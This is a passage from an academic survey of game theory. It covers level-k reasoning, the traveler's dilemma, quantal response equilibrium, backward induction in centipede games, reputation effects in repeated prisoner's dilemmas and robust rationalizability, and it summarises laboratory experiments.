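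The fall from 93 to 22 per cent over three further levels also fits fading confidence better than constant confidence. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the ring stops at four players and the structure theorem's implications depend on whether confidence keeps falling at much higher orders. But contagion that takes 20 steps would require a kind of reasoning that most subjects didn't show at the third step.

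### Whether depth is a stable trait

If each person had a fixed depth of reasoning, an analyst could measure it in one game and use it to predict behaviour in another. In 2015, Sotiris Georganas, Paul Healy and Roberto Weber tested whether depth is fixed by estimating the same people's levels of reasoning in two families of games. People's levels were fairly consistent within one family but not within the other, and their levels in one family did not correlate with their levels in the other. Knowing which of two people had the higher level in the first family didn't even help to predict which would have the higher level in the second.

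One explanation is that people decide how far to reason by weighing the effort against what they could gain. In experiments testing this idea, subjects' choices changed with the stakes, with whom they thought they were playing, and with what they thought their opponents believed about them. If this explanation is right, measured depth depends on the situation as well as the person, so someone who stops after two steps against a stranger may go further against an opponent with a reputation for cleverness.

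Depth of reasoning still seems to depend partly on ability. In another set of games, subjects who scored higher on an index of cognitive ability tended to behave like higher types, but even the best reasoners rarely went beyond level 2. They had little to gain by doing so, because a level-2 player could expect to earn about 99 per cent as much as someone with accurate beliefs about the other subjects, and a level-1 player about 96 per cent.

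The usual models also assume that every player responds to lower levels, which excludes a person who thinks her opponent reasons further than she does. Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland's *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (2022) proposes a way to detect behaviour outside these models, including that of players with such beliefs, and tests it in an experiment. Such a player knows that she can't work out what the other will do, so a level-k analysis would wrongly attribute her choice to a definite number of steps of reasoning.

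## When small errors in choice stay small and when they are multiplied

The players in the previous section may stop reasoning early, but most of the models assume they choose the best response to their beliefs about their opponents. Real people often choose something slightly worse. The size of such an error can be measured by how much payoff the player loses or by how far behaviour moves from the prediction, and an error that is small by the first measure can be very large by the second.

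### The traveler's dilemma

Kaushik Basu introduced the *traveler's dilemma* in 1994. An airline loses two travellers' suitcases, which contain identical antiques. Each traveller claims a whole number within a fixed range without seeing the other's claim, and the airline pays both the lower claim. If the claims differ, it adds a reward R to the lower claimant's payment and deducts R from the higher claimant's.

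Suppose claims can run from 180 to 300 and R is 5. If both travellers claim 300, each gets 300, but a traveller who switches to 299 gets 304. Claiming 300 is therefore never a best response. Once 300 is deleted, 299 is never a best response, and after 120 such deletions only 180 remains. For any R above 1, 180 is the only rationalizable claim and the only Nash equilibrium, so no small doubt about payoffs changes the prediction.

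Yet two travellers who both claim 300 each forgo only 4. With a tolerance of 4, every common claim from 180 to 300 is therefore an approximate equilibrium. In any fixed finite game, approximate equilibria approach exact ones as the tolerance shrinks to zero, but no single tolerance is small enough for all games. Here the gain from undercutting a common claim is R − 1, which can be arbitrarily close to 0 while claims of 300 remain 120 above the equilibrium.

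Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, had 50 students play this game once with R = 180 and once with R = 5, with other games in between. With R = 180, close to 80 per cent claimed 180, and the average claim was 201. With R = 5, about the same share made claims at the top of the range, and the average was 280.

Practice doesn't remove the effect. In a 1999 experiment by Monica Capra and colleagues, which Goeree and Holt summarise, students played repeatedly against randomly chosen partners and could claim any amount from 80 to 200. The table shows average claims in the last three rounds. The Nash prediction is 80 in every column.

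| R | 5 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 50 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average claim | 195 | 186 | 119 | 138 | 85 | 81 |

With R = 5, average claims rose from about 180 in the first round to 196 in the fifth. Knowing the theory doesn't seem to remove the effect either. Basu's original version, analysed in *Diversity enables the jump towards cooperation for the Traveler's Dilemma*, has claims from 2 to 100 and R = 2. According to *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, 38 of 45 game theorists chose a claim between 90 and 100.

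R matters so much because it determines how much a traveller can lose by raising her claim. If she raises it by 1, she gains 1 if the other traveller has claimed more than her new figure, loses R if he has claimed exactly her old figure, and loses R − 1 if he has claimed exactly her new one. If she thinks he is equally likely to make any claim from 180 to 300, her best claim (a level-1 claim, in the terms of the previous section) is 290 or 291 when R is 5, and 180 when R is 180. The large penalty makes the equilibrium claim a good choice even for someone who hasn't worked through the deletions.

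Becchetti, Basu and Stanca, in *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma* (2008), varied the two players' penalties separately. Changing a player's own penalty had the same effect on her claims as changing both. Raising only the other player's penalty lowered her claims when her own penalty was low, but had no significant effect when her own was high. Players also mispredicted claims when the penalties differed, and risk aversion largely explained how their choices changed between treatments. So the data don't show that errors alone keep claims high.

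### Small private losses with large collective effects

When both travellers claim 300 instead of 180, each forgoes 4 but ends up 120 richer. Akerlof and Yellen found a similar gap between private losses and collective effects in a 1985 model of the business cycle, where some firms leave prices and wages unchanged after a change in the money supply. A firm's profit curve is almost flat near the best price, so missing that price slightly loses the firm an amount proportional to the square of the shock. The effect on output and employment is proportional to the shock itself. A shock a tenth as large therefore causes about a hundredth of the loss to the firm but about a tenth of the effect on the economy.

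*Demand Disturbances and Aggregate Fluctuations* makes a similar argument about a competitive economy. In the classical version, a rise in demand changes prices but not output. If some firms respond to higher demand by hiring and producing more, which costs them very little, changes in demand affect output as well.

### How other players' responses multiply an error

The collective effect also depends on how everyone else responds. Suppose that in a large group each player's best action is a fixed number plus *m* times the group's average action, with *m* below 1. If everyone chooses their best action, the group is at an equilibrium. Now let a share *s* of the players choose an action *d* units above that equilibrium, whatever the others do. If the average moves by Δ, the remaining players' best action moves by *m*Δ, so

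$$\Delta = sd+(1-s)m\Delta, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad \Delta=\frac{sd}{1-m(1-s)}.$$

With *s* = 0.05 and *d* = 50, the errors alone would move the average by 2.5. If *m* is 0.95, the other players raise their choices in response to the errors and then to one another's increases, and the average moves by about 26. If *m* is −0.95, the others offset part of the errors, and the average moves by only about 1.3. The guessing game in the previous section has *m* = 2/3, so the same 5 per cent of naive players moves the average by about 6.8.

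Economists call actions *strategic complements* when higher actions by others make a player want to choose a higher action too, and *strategic substitutes* when they make her want to choose a lower one. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1989), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Complements*, asked whether sophisticated or naive people have a disproportionate effect on an economy with complements. In the linear game, the naive players do. They are 5 per cent of the players, so a proportionate effect would move the average by 5 per cent of 50, or 2.5, but they move it by 25. With substitutes, the sophisticated players have the disproportionate effect. Haltiwanger and Waldman (1991), in *Responders versus Non-responders*, developed a more general framework for groups in which some people react to a change and others don't, and applied it to near-rational behaviour.

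The multiplier also shows how far an approximate equilibrium can be from an exact one. Suppose a player's loss is the square of her distance from her best action. If the tolerance for losses is 0.01, each player can miss her best action by up to 0.1. If everyone misses by 0.1 in the same direction, the average action differs from its exact equilibrium value by 0.1/(1 − *m*), which is 2 when *m* is 0.95 and about 0.05 when *m* is −0.95.

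Fehr and Tyran (2008), in *Limited Rationality and Strategic Interaction*, compared the two cases in experiments on how prices adjust after a monetary shock. Prices reached the new equilibrium extremely quickly when they were substitutes. When they were complements, they adjusted very slowly, and the shock had relatively large real effects.

The formula takes the share of people who err as given, but the experiments suggest that this share depends on the environment. Subjects formed flexible, forward-looking expectations with substitutes, but with complements their expectations adapted only slowly to past outcomes. Fehr and Tyran attribute the difference in adjustment to these expectations.

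One possible reason is that errors reduce a player's payoff less when actions are complements. In the example with *m* = 0.95, the best action rises by about 24, so a player who chooses 50 above the original equilibrium misses the new best action by about 26. With *m* = −0.95, she misses it by about 51. If losses are quadratic, her loss is about four times as large with substitutes, which gives her more reason to notice the error.

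### Errors that players expect of one another

In the linear game, a fixed group of people errs and everyone else chooses perfectly. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, instead let every player err and expect errors from the others. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, players choose better actions more often but not always, and their beliefs about how often the others choose each action are correct. In the most common version, the *logit* equilibrium, player *i* chooses action *j* with probability

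$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\lambda \bar u_{ij}(p)}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda \bar u_{ik}(p)}},$$

where ū*ᵢⱼ*(*p*) is the expected payoff from action *j* when the others choose with the probabilities in *p*. The number λ measures precision. When λ is 0, players choose all actions equally often, and as λ grows they come closer to always choosing a best response.

In the A/B game, B is worth 5*q* − 3, so in a symmetric logit equilibrium the probability *q* of choosing B solves

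$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda(5q-3)}}.$$

| λ | Equilibrium probability of B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 0.003, 0.67 or 0.98 |

When λ is 2, there is one solution close to each of the game's three Nash equilibria. When λ is 1, only the solution near (A, A) exists. At this lower value, a player who is certain that the other will choose B still chooses A by mistake 12 per cent of the time. If she expects the other to make this mistake as often as she does, she chooses B only 80 per cent of the time. If she expects the other to choose B only 80 per cent of the time, she chooses it 73 per cent of the time. Repeating this step lowers the figure to 66, 58 and 47 per cent, and it eventually settles at 6 per cent.

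When λ is 2, the same process starts with a mistake rate of 1.8 per cent and stops at 2.2 per cent. Mistakes near (B, B) stay small only if λ is above about 1.38, the value at which a player who is certain that the other will choose B errs about 6 per cent of the time. Mistakes grow less near (A, A), because A remains the better action until the other player chooses B more than 60 per cent of the time. Even when λ is 1, a player who is certain that the other will choose A errs 4.7 per cent of the time, and the rate rises only to 6.4 per cent when each player takes the other's mistakes into account.

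As λ grows without limit, logit equilibria approach Nash equilibria, but some Nash equilibria have no logit equilibria nearby. One example is the non-strict equilibrium (B, B) in state a of the e-mail game. In a logit equilibrium, the opponent chooses A with positive probability, which gives A a higher expected payoff than B, so each player chooses B less than half the time however large λ is.

McKelvey and Palfrey also show that the logit form selects a single Nash equilibrium in almost every game. The selection starts from equal probabilities at λ = 0 and follows the solution as λ increases. In the A/B game this leads to (A, A), the risk-dominant equilibrium, but the selection depends on errors taking the logit form.

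In the traveler's dilemma, errors push claims up. If the other traveler's claims are spread over many numbers, he is unlikely to have chosen the exact number that would make a slightly higher claim lose money. When R, the penalty for making the higher claim, is small, claiming more is therefore worthwhile, which makes high claims attractive to him too. Goeree and Holt report that the distributions of claims in the last five rounds of Capra and colleagues' experiment were close to a logit equilibrium.

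### Payoff changes that leave the equilibria alone

A Nash equilibrium depends only on which action is best, but the logit rule also depends on how much better it is. Goeree and Holt tested whether the size of this difference matters with other pairs of games, each played once. In one pair, two players choose efforts between 110 and 170. Each gets the lower of the two efforts minus *c* times her own effort, so any common effort is an equilibrium if *c* is between 0 and 1. Starting from a common effort, a player who raises her effort by one unit loses *c*, and one who lowers it by one unit loses 1 − *c*. When *c* was 0.1, efforts clustered at 170, and when it was 0.9, most were at or near 110.

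In each of two auctions, two bidders had private values for a prize. Bids were in whole dollars, and the higher bidder won and paid her bid. The three equally likely values were $0, $2 and $5 in the first auction and $0, $3 and $6 in the second. Both auctions had only one equilibrium, in which bidders with the low, middle and high values bid $0, $1 and $2. For a bidder with the middle value, bidding a dollar too much costs $0.50 on average in the first auction and $0.17 in the second, while bidding a dollar too little costs $0.17 in the first and $0.50 in the second. In the first auction, 15 of the 16 bidders with the middle value bid $1. In the second, only 5 of 18 did, and the other 13 bid more.

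Players also seem to expect others to make mistakes that cost little. In another pair of games, the first player could take a safe payoff or a risk that paid off only if the second player made the choice that was better for both. Most first players took the risk when a bad choice would cost the second player a substantial amount, but most played safe when it would cost only 2 cents. In a third version, Goeree and Holt multiplied the other payoffs by five but kept the cost of the bad choice at 2 cents, and the first player played safe in 80 per cent of pairs. Some first players may have feared rivalry or spite instead of mistakes, since the second player could also act on those motives for only 2 cents.

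Sometimes the most popular action was one that no Nash equilibrium uses. In a game devised by David Kreps, one of the column player's four actions always pays 30 cents. The others pay at most 50 cents and can lose the player $1 or more. About two-thirds of column players chose the safe action, and adding $3 to every payoff, so that nobody could lose money, barely changed that share. Since 68 per cent of row players in the original version chose the top row, the safe action was also the column player's best choice on average.

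### What a good fit shows

Quantal response equilibrium fits many experiments well, but Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) showed in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* that a good fit in a single game may be no evidence for the model. In the model's general form, each player adds a random error with mean zero to the expected payoff of each action and then chooses the action with the highest total. One particular distribution of errors gives the logit formula. They proved that if the analyst is free to choose the distribution, the model can reproduce any pattern in which players choose every action with positive probability. This remains true if the analyst requires the errors to be independent across actions or to have the same distribution for every action, as long as she doesn't require both.

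In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on higher-order beliefs, defecting gives a payoff 1 higher than cooperating, whatever the other player does. Errors that average zero can nevertheless lead 90 per cent of players to cooperate. This happens if the error on cooperation is +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and defection has no error, because cooperation then looks better exactly 90 per cent of the time.

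The usual logit assumption, which makes errors independent and identically distributed, rules this out. Haile and colleagues warn that tests of the concept depend on such assumptions, but say their result is not a criticism of the concept itself. Goeree, Holt and Thomas Palfrey replied in 2005 with a *regular* version that restricts choices directly. Players must choose each action with positive probability and choose actions with higher expected payoffs more often. The probability of an action must also vary smoothly with expected payoffs and rise with that action's own expected payoff. The prisoner's dilemma example violates these conditions because most players choose the action that pays less.

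*Quantal Response Equilibrium in Normal-Form Games* uses a game of asymmetric matching pennies to show that these conditions are strong even without a formula for the errors. The version from the previous section, with one payoff raised to 320, illustrates this. Let *p* be the probability that the row player chooses the row with that payoff, and *q* the probability that the column player chooses the column with it. That row pays her 320*q* − 40 more than the other row, and that column pays him 80*p* − 40 less than the other column.

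In a regular equilibrium, *p* must be above 1/2. If it were 1/2 or less, the column player would choose the raised column at least half the time, which would make the raised row much better for the row player and so put *p* above 1/2, a contradiction. The equilibrium also has *q* between 1/8 and 1/2, and together these limits exclude over four-fifths of all possible combinations of *p* and *q*. Goeree and Holt observed *p* = 0.96 and *q* = 0.16, which are within the limits. The logit formula is stricter. If both players have the same λ and care only about expected money, *p* can reach only about 0.85, whatever λ is. The observed *p* is higher than that, but with only 25 row players the difference isn't decisive.

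A later experiment with the same payoffs gave a different result. In *Revisiting the Asymmetric Matching Pennies Contradiction in China* (Leng, Lian and colleagues, 2023), students at Tsinghua University played for 50 rounds and could see the history of their own games. Row players' choices were on average only about three percentage points from the equilibrium's even split. In one session, column players chose the column with the raised payoff about 29 per cent of the time. This made the row with the raised payoff worth about 53 more per round than the other row, but row players hardly favoured it.

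Repetition alone probably doesn't explain this, because row players in earlier experiments with repeated play were still 10 to 15 points from equilibrium. Leng and colleagues suggest that their subjects may have been better at taking another person's perspective. The researchers can reconcile their data with quantal response equilibrium by assuming that players are spiteful, whereas Goeree and Holt's data imply that players are altruistic.

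Haile and colleagues recommend tests that hold the error distribution fixed while the game changes. They report that a single distribution accounts for how claims vary with the penalty in the traveler's dilemma, but that a formal test on auction data rejected a fixed distribution, and that a fixed distribution also predicted poorly across a wider set of games. The best-fitting distribution also seems to change with payoff size and players' experience. An analyst who wants to predict play in a new game must therefore estimate how precise the players will be in that game. This estimate can affect which equilibria the model predicts. In the A/B game, the equilibrium near (B, B) disappears if λ is 1 instead of 2.

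## Backward induction and repeated play with a slight chance of an unusual opponent

When players meet more than once, each can learn about the other from earlier moves, and can choose moves based on what the other will learn from them. A small doubt about the opponent can therefore change behaviour much more than it could in a single choice.

Two players play a prisoner's dilemma N times, and both know N. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. *Backward induction* solves the game starting from the last round, where both defect because there is no later play to influence. They also defect in the round before, because nothing they do there can change the last round, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Over 100 rounds, each player gets 100, whereas constant cooperation would have given each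 300.

The *centipede game*, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981, has the same structure but lets the players move one at a time. At each move a player either stops the game or passes. In this four-move version the first payoff is Ann's:

| Ann stops at move 1 | Bob stops at move 2 | Ann stops at move 3 | Bob stops at move 4 | Nobody stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 1, 4 | 4, 3 | 3, 6 | 6, 5 |

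At move 4 Bob prefers 6 to 5, so he stops. Ann therefore stops at move 3, where she gets 4 instead of 3. Bob then does better to stop at move 2, and Ann stops at move 1. They get 2 and 1, although both would have got more if the game had reached move 3.

### Whether common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction

Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome in games where players move one at a time and see every earlier move. His proof assumes that no player's payoffs contain ties. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), it is enough to rule out relevant ties, which roughly means that no player is ever indifferent between outcomes that her own choice decides between.

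The theorem requires each player to be disposed to choose rationally at all of her moves, including those she knows play will never reach. Without this requirement, the result does not hold in general. Suppose Ann can take 2 or let Bob choose between an outcome that gives her 3 and him 1, and one that gives both of them 0. Under backward induction, she lets him choose. But if she knows that he would pick the second outcome, she takes the 2, and Bob makes no irrational choice because he never gets to move.

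*On the Centipede Game* (Aumann 1998) uses a different argument to show that common knowledge of rationality at the moves play actually reaches is enough to make the game end at the first move. Suppose this common knowledge holds at the start, and consider the latest move that play can reach in any state where it holds. If that is move 3, everyone knows that the game never goes past it. When Bob passes at move 2, he then knows that he will get 3 when he could have had 4 by stopping, which contradicts his rationality. The same contradiction rules out every other move except the first.

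For the theorem to hold, each choice must also be judged by what the player knows when making it. Aumann describes a three-move version in which both players pass, even though it is common knowledge that nobody makes a choice they knew *at the start* to be inferior. Bob's pass meets this condition because at the start he can't exclude a state in which Ann would pass again later. By the time he moves he can exclude it, since in that state she would already have stopped.

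The critics ask what Bob should think if Ann passes at move 1. If the backward induction argument is sound, a rational Ann stops there. *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) points out that Bob, on seeing her pass, might doubt that she is rational, or that she believes he is, or have some doubt at a higher level. He should then pass too if he thinks the chance that she will pass again is more than one in three, because stopping now gets him 4, while passing gets him 3 if she stops at move 3 and lets him get 6 at move 4 if she passes. A rational Ann who foresees this has a good reason to pass at move 1.

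Binmore has argued since 1987 that rational players need not follow backward induction once somebody has departed from it. Reny (1995), in *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, makes a related point about a particular game, where players can rationally depart from backward induction even when rationality is common belief at the start, if it doesn't remain so throughout play.

Aumann and Robert Stalnaker reached opposite conclusions from what look like the same assumptions. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, Halpern traces the disagreement to the phrase "if the player were to reach this move". For Aumann, imagining that Bob reaches move 2 doesn't change what Ann would do at move 3, but for Stalnaker it may, because Bob can revise his opinion of her.

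The disagreement is less about the mathematics than about which assumption should be called common knowledge of rationality. Aumann's theorem requires knowledge to mean absolute certainty that cannot be mistaken, and he warns that belief with probability 1 is not enough. When rationality is common knowledge in his sense, Ann stops at once and Bob never has to interpret a pass. When players merely start out certain, they can be surprised and need some way to respond. Dekel and Gul report that common certainty of rationality then does not imply backward induction. *Interpreting Knowledge in the Backward Induction Problem* (2012), by one of the theorem's opponents, accepts that a suitable reinterpretation of knowledge can justify Aumann's theorem.

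In the four-move game, common certainty of rationality at the start still allows players to pass. Bob never passes at move 4, and Ann, being certain of this, never plans to pass at move 3. But Bob may pass at move 2. He begins certain that Ann will stop immediately, so if she passes, he has to form a new belief, which his original certainty doesn't restrict. He may decide that she always passes. Ann may expect this reaction, so she may pass at move 1 and stop at move 3. The backward-induction prediction therefore fails, and the game can end at any of the first three moves, even though each player is rational and initially assigns probability 1 to the other's rationality, at every level.

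### How little doubt is needed

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, suppose that with some positive probability r the opponent cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for good, and that otherwise he always defects. The other player could defect in every round, or he could cooperate until the last round, switching to defection earlier if the opponent defects.

Against the reciprocating opponent, the cooperative plan earns 3(N − 1) + 5 = 3N + 2, while constant defection earns 5 + (N − 1) = N + 4. Against the other opponent, the cooperative plan loses 1 in the first round and nothing after that. It is the better plan when

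$$r(2N-2) > 1-r, \qquad\text{or}\qquad r>\frac{1}{2N-1}.$$

For the first-round test to be worthwhile, r must be above about 5 per cent with 10 rounds, but 0.5 per cent is enough with 100. The threshold falls because a longer game increases the possible reward but not the loss from testing.

A more forgiving opponent lowers the requirement further. Against tit-for-tat, a player can defect in the first round and, if the opponent cooperated, restore cooperation by cooperating once while the opponent retaliates. If the opponent defected, the player keeps defecting. This strategy earns 3N + 1 against tit-for-tat and loses nothing against a constant defector. So if ordinary opponents always defected, constant defection would be a mistake for every positive r in any game of at least three rounds.

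These calculations take the ordinary opponent's behaviour as given, but he has a reason to change it. If he copies the reciprocating type, the other player will go on cooperating with him. David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson worked out the consequences in 1982. They assumed that one player might, with a small probability, be committed to tit-for-tat, and proved that in every *sequential equilibrium* the number of rounds in which anybody defects has an upper bound that doesn't depend on N. (A sequential equilibrium requires players to choose well after every history, given beliefs that fit what they have seen.)

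A version of the argument for the payoffs used here shows where the bound comes from. Bob is the player who might be committed, and Ann is the other player. Payoffs are measured as the excess over the 1 per round that a player gets from mutual defection.

1. If Bob ever departs from tit-for-tat, he reveals that he is ordinary. Backward induction then applies, and both defect until the end.
2. As long as he hasn't, Ann gives tit-for-tat a probability of at least r. Suppose that *k* rounds remain and she cooperated in the last one. She can cooperate until he defects on her or the final round arrives, which earns her at least r(2*k* + 2) − (1 − r) = r(2*k* + 3) − 1. Her equilibrium payoff can't be lower. It is at least this high when Bob really follows tit-for-tat, because an ordinary Bob's departures only hurt her.
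3. A player who follows tit-for-tat can never fall more than 5 behind, since he retaliates after one defection. By copying it to the end, an ordinary Bob therefore gets at least r(2*k* + 3) − 6. By defecting on Ann now he gets at most 4, and nothing afterwards. He prefers to copy whenever *k* is at least 5/r.
4. While more than 5/r rounds remain, Ann is thus certain to face tit-for-tat, against which defecting loses money. She might still do it if it led to better treatment in the final phase. But that phase has a fixed length, so it can repay only a fixed number of lost rounds.

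With r = 0.01, Bob follows tit-for-tat until at most 500 rounds remain. This bound is crude and does not restrict play in a game of 100 rounds, but it implies cooperation in almost every round of a game of 100,000. The prediction depends on the order in which N is made large and r is made small. For any fixed r, ordinary players cooperate almost all the time if N is large enough, but they return to almost constant defection if N is held fixed and r is made small enough.

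### Other unusual opponents lead elsewhere

The prediction that a little doubt leads to cooperation depends on the doubt being about tit-for-tat. Suppose instead that the unusual type cooperates in two rounds out of three and defects in the third, but defects permanently if the other player ever fails to cooperate. Going along with this type yields an average of (3 + 3 + 0)/3 = 2 per round, which is still better than the 1 from mutual defection. An ordinary player who passes for this type averages 11/3, so he has even more reason to imitate it than to imitate tit-for-tat.

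Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin generalised this in 1986. Take any feasible pair of average payoffs in which each player gets more than the others can hold him to. One can construct an unusual type, as improbable as one likes, such that a long enough finite game has an equilibrium with approximately those payoffs. An analyst who knows only that there is a 1 per cent chance of *something* odd therefore can't say much about a long game. She needs to know which oddities the players have in mind. (The unrefinable folk theorem reaches a similar conclusion by changing only high orders of belief.)

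Reputation gives a much sharper prediction when only one player is there for the long run. In 1989 Fudenberg and David Levine studied a patient player who meets a sequence of opponents. Each opponent plays once, cares only about that round and sees what happened before. If there is some chance that the patient player is committed to the action she would most like to commit to publicly, she gets nearly what that commitment would be worth in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other unusual types are possible.

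The A/B game shows why. A patient player would like to commit to B, since opponents would then choose B and she would get 2. Say they give probability 0.01 to her being committed to it. An opponent chooses A only if he thinks she will choose B with probability at most 3/5. If she does choose B, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability that she is committed by at least 5/3. That probability can't exceed 1, so if she always chooses B, the number of opponents who choose A is at most

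$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln (5/3)} \approx 9.$$

Each of these opponents lowers her payoff from 2 to −3, so she loses at most 45 in total. Over 1,000 rounds she is guaranteed at least 1,955 out of a possible 2,000. With a prior of one in a thousand, the number of such opponents rises only to 13. In this game, the global-games approach leads to A and a reputation for commitment leads to B, though the doubt is tiny in both cases.

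The bound relies on opponents who don't look ahead. A long-lived opponent may choose A even when he expects B, if he fears that choosing B will lead to punishment later, and the argument gives him no reason to revise his beliefs about histories that never occur. The bound also doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma, because an opponent who plays only once defects whatever he expects.

Roy Radner found in 1980 that cooperation in a long finite game doesn't require unusual types if players accept small losses. Suppose both players intend to cooperate in every round and to punish any defection permanently. The best deviation is to defect in the last round, which gains 2. That averages 0.2 per round when N is 10 and 0.02 when N is 100, so cooperation to the end is an approximate equilibrium for any tolerance above 2/N. As with the alarm in the first section, the forgone gain is small only on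 average, because a player in the last round can still get 5 instead of 3 by defecting.

### Predictions that survive in dynamic games

The analyst may want a solution concept whose predictions hold whatever small doubts the players have. *Weak rationalizability* assumes that players choose rationally at every move they reach and that this is common belief at the start. It doesn't restrict how they explain an unexpected move, except that the explanation must fit what they know for certain about payoffs. In the four-move centipede game, it allows Ann to stop at move 1 or 3 and Bob at move 2 or 4, as found above.

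*Robust Predictions in Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (Wang, 2026) credits Penta with proving that the predictions of weak rationalizability, like those of ordinary rationalizability, survive small errors about higher-order beliefs. Penta also proved a structure theorem for weak rationalizability, under a richness condition suited to games with several moves. The theorem implies that no sharper prediction is robust when there is enough uncertainty about payoffs.

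*Strong rationalizability*, also known as extensive-form rationalizability, adds the requirement that a player who sees an unexpected move must keep believing that the other player is rational for as long as some rational plan could explain the move. In the centipede game, this restores backward induction. A rational Ann who is certain that Bob would stop at move 4 never passes at move 3. If she passes at move 1, the only sensible explanation is that she plans to stop at move 3, so Bob stops at move 2. Ann foresees this and stops at move 1.

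But the argument works only if Bob can't think of another explanation for Ann's pass. Suppose he can conceive that Ann would get 10 instead of 3 if he stopped at move 4, which would make passing at move 3 rational for her. He gives this payoff probability zero at the start, and everyone knows that. When she passes, he can conclude that she does have this payoff and will pass again, so he passes too. An Ann with the original payoffs can expect him to do this, and the set of predictions is again as large as under weak rationalizability.

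Differences in what the players take for granted about payoffs can also weaken predictions, as *Heterogeneously Perceived Incentives in Dynamic Environments* (2021) shows. In one of its examples, a disagreement of 1/*n* about a single payoff adds to the outcomes that strong rationalizability allows, however large *n* is. A simple case suggests how this can happen. Ann can take 2 or enter a further game in which she thinks she can get up to 2 + 1/*n*. Bob is permanently certain that she can get at most 2 − 1/*n*. If she enters, he can't find any rational plan that explains her choice, so strong rationalizability no longer restricts what he believes about her next move. *Backward rationalizability* keeps its single prediction in the paper's example. It requires players to expect rational choices from the current point on, whatever has happened, but doesn't require them to explain past choices.

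Wang shows that strong rationalizability holds up better when the analyst is sure which payoffs the players regard as possible and may be wrong only about their initial beliefs. It then robustly narrows the predictions of weak rationalizability. It no longer narrows them when so many payoffs are possible that the structure theorem holds.

Which payoffs count as possible can matter a great deal, even when everybody initially believes in the same ones. In Wang's first example, player 1 can stay out, which gives both players 2, or enter and choose left or right. Player 2 also chooses left or right, without seeing her choice. If they match, both get 3. If they don't, player 2 gets 0, and player 1 gets ω if she chose left and −ω if she chose right. The players start with common belief that ω is 0, and the analyst considers three assumptions about what else it could be:

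- If ω can only be 0, every plan is rationalizable. Player 1 may even stay out, since entering is worth 1.5 to her when she thinks left and right equally likely.
- If ω could also be 4, entering and choosing left is dominant for a player 1 who knows that it is 4. Contagion can start from her, and the sharpest robust prediction is that player 1 enters and both choose left.
- If ω could be 4 or −4, contagion can also start from a type for whom entering and choosing right is dominant. A player 1 who expects each kind of opponent with probability 1/2 stays out. Nearby types can then have any of the three plans as their only rationalizable one, so no robust prediction can exclude any of them.

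Players might doubt the rules rather than the payoffs. Wang extends earlier work by Penta and Peio Zuazo-Garin on games that look simultaneous but in which one player may be able to see the other's action. In the A/B game, this doubt favours B. A player who is certain her choice is visible gets 2 from B and 0 from A, so she chooses B. A player who is certain of facing her also chooses B, as does a player who is certain of facing that second player, and so on. Such a chain of beliefs never leads to A, because B is always a best response for someone who expects the other player to choose B or to copy her.

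### What people do in centipede games and repeated dilemmas

In 1992 Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey reported the first centipede experiments. The players started with two piles of money, 40 cents and 10 cents, and both piles doubled with every pass. Whoever stopped took the larger pile. The first player stopped at the first move in only 37 of 662 games. The rate was 7 per cent in the four-move version, 1 per cent in a six-move version and 15 per cent in a four-move version with quadrupled stakes.

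Passing doesn't require much optimism in this game. Suppose a player can stop and take X. If she passes and the other player stops, she gets X/2, but if he passes too, she can have 4X. She should therefore pass if she thinks the probability that he will pass is above 1/7. McKelvey and Palfrey suggested that players suspect some opponents are altruists who always pass, and estimated that about 5 per cent of players are.

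If 5 per cent of players were unusual and the rest were rational and knew this figure, nobody would stop at the first move. At the second, a rational player would pass about 32 per cent of the time, just often enough to make the first player indifferent between stopping and passing at her next move. The table compares the predicted share of games ending at each point with the observed share in the four-move version.

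| Game ends at | Backward induction | Equilibrium with 5% altruists | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move 1 | 100% | 0% | 7% |
| Move 2 | 0% | 65% | 36% |
| Move 3 | 0% | 30% | 37% |
| Move 4 | 0% | 4% | 15% |
| Nobody stops | 0% | 1% | 5% |

A small chance that the opponent is an altruist explains the most striking failure of backward induction, which is that players pass at the first move, but people still passed more often than it implies. McKelvey and Palfrey's model fits better because it also allows for mistakes and for differences in how common players expect altruists to be. The data can't show how much of the passing is due to altruism and how much to error.

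Chess players are used to working backwards and know that other chess players are too, so they should come closer to common knowledge of rationality. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij tested them in 2009. At chess tournaments, 69 per cent of first movers stopped immediately, and every grandmaster did. In a laboratory, students stopped at the first move about 3 per cent of the time against other students and about 30 per cent against chess players. The students' ability to reason can't have changed between the two conditions, so the difference probably comes from what they expected of their opponents.

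Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff found nothing like this when they ran the centipede game with chess players in a 2011 study. Only about 4 per cent stopped at the first move, and none of the 16 grandmasters did. The same people also played races to 100, in which two players take turns adding a number from a fixed range to a running total and whoever reaches 100 wins. If the range is 1 to 9, a player who gets to a multiple of 10 can reach the next one whatever the opponent does. Many of the chess players solved these races, but their success didn't predict what they did in the centipede game.

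The race tests backward induction more cleanly than the centipede game does, because its winning strategy works against any opponent. In the centipede game, stopping at once is best only for a player who thinks the other is unlikely to pass, so a grandmaster who passes may be reasoning correctly about an opponent he expects to pass too. This doesn't explain why the grandmasters in the first study all expected their opponents to stop, and the conflict between the two results remains unresolved.

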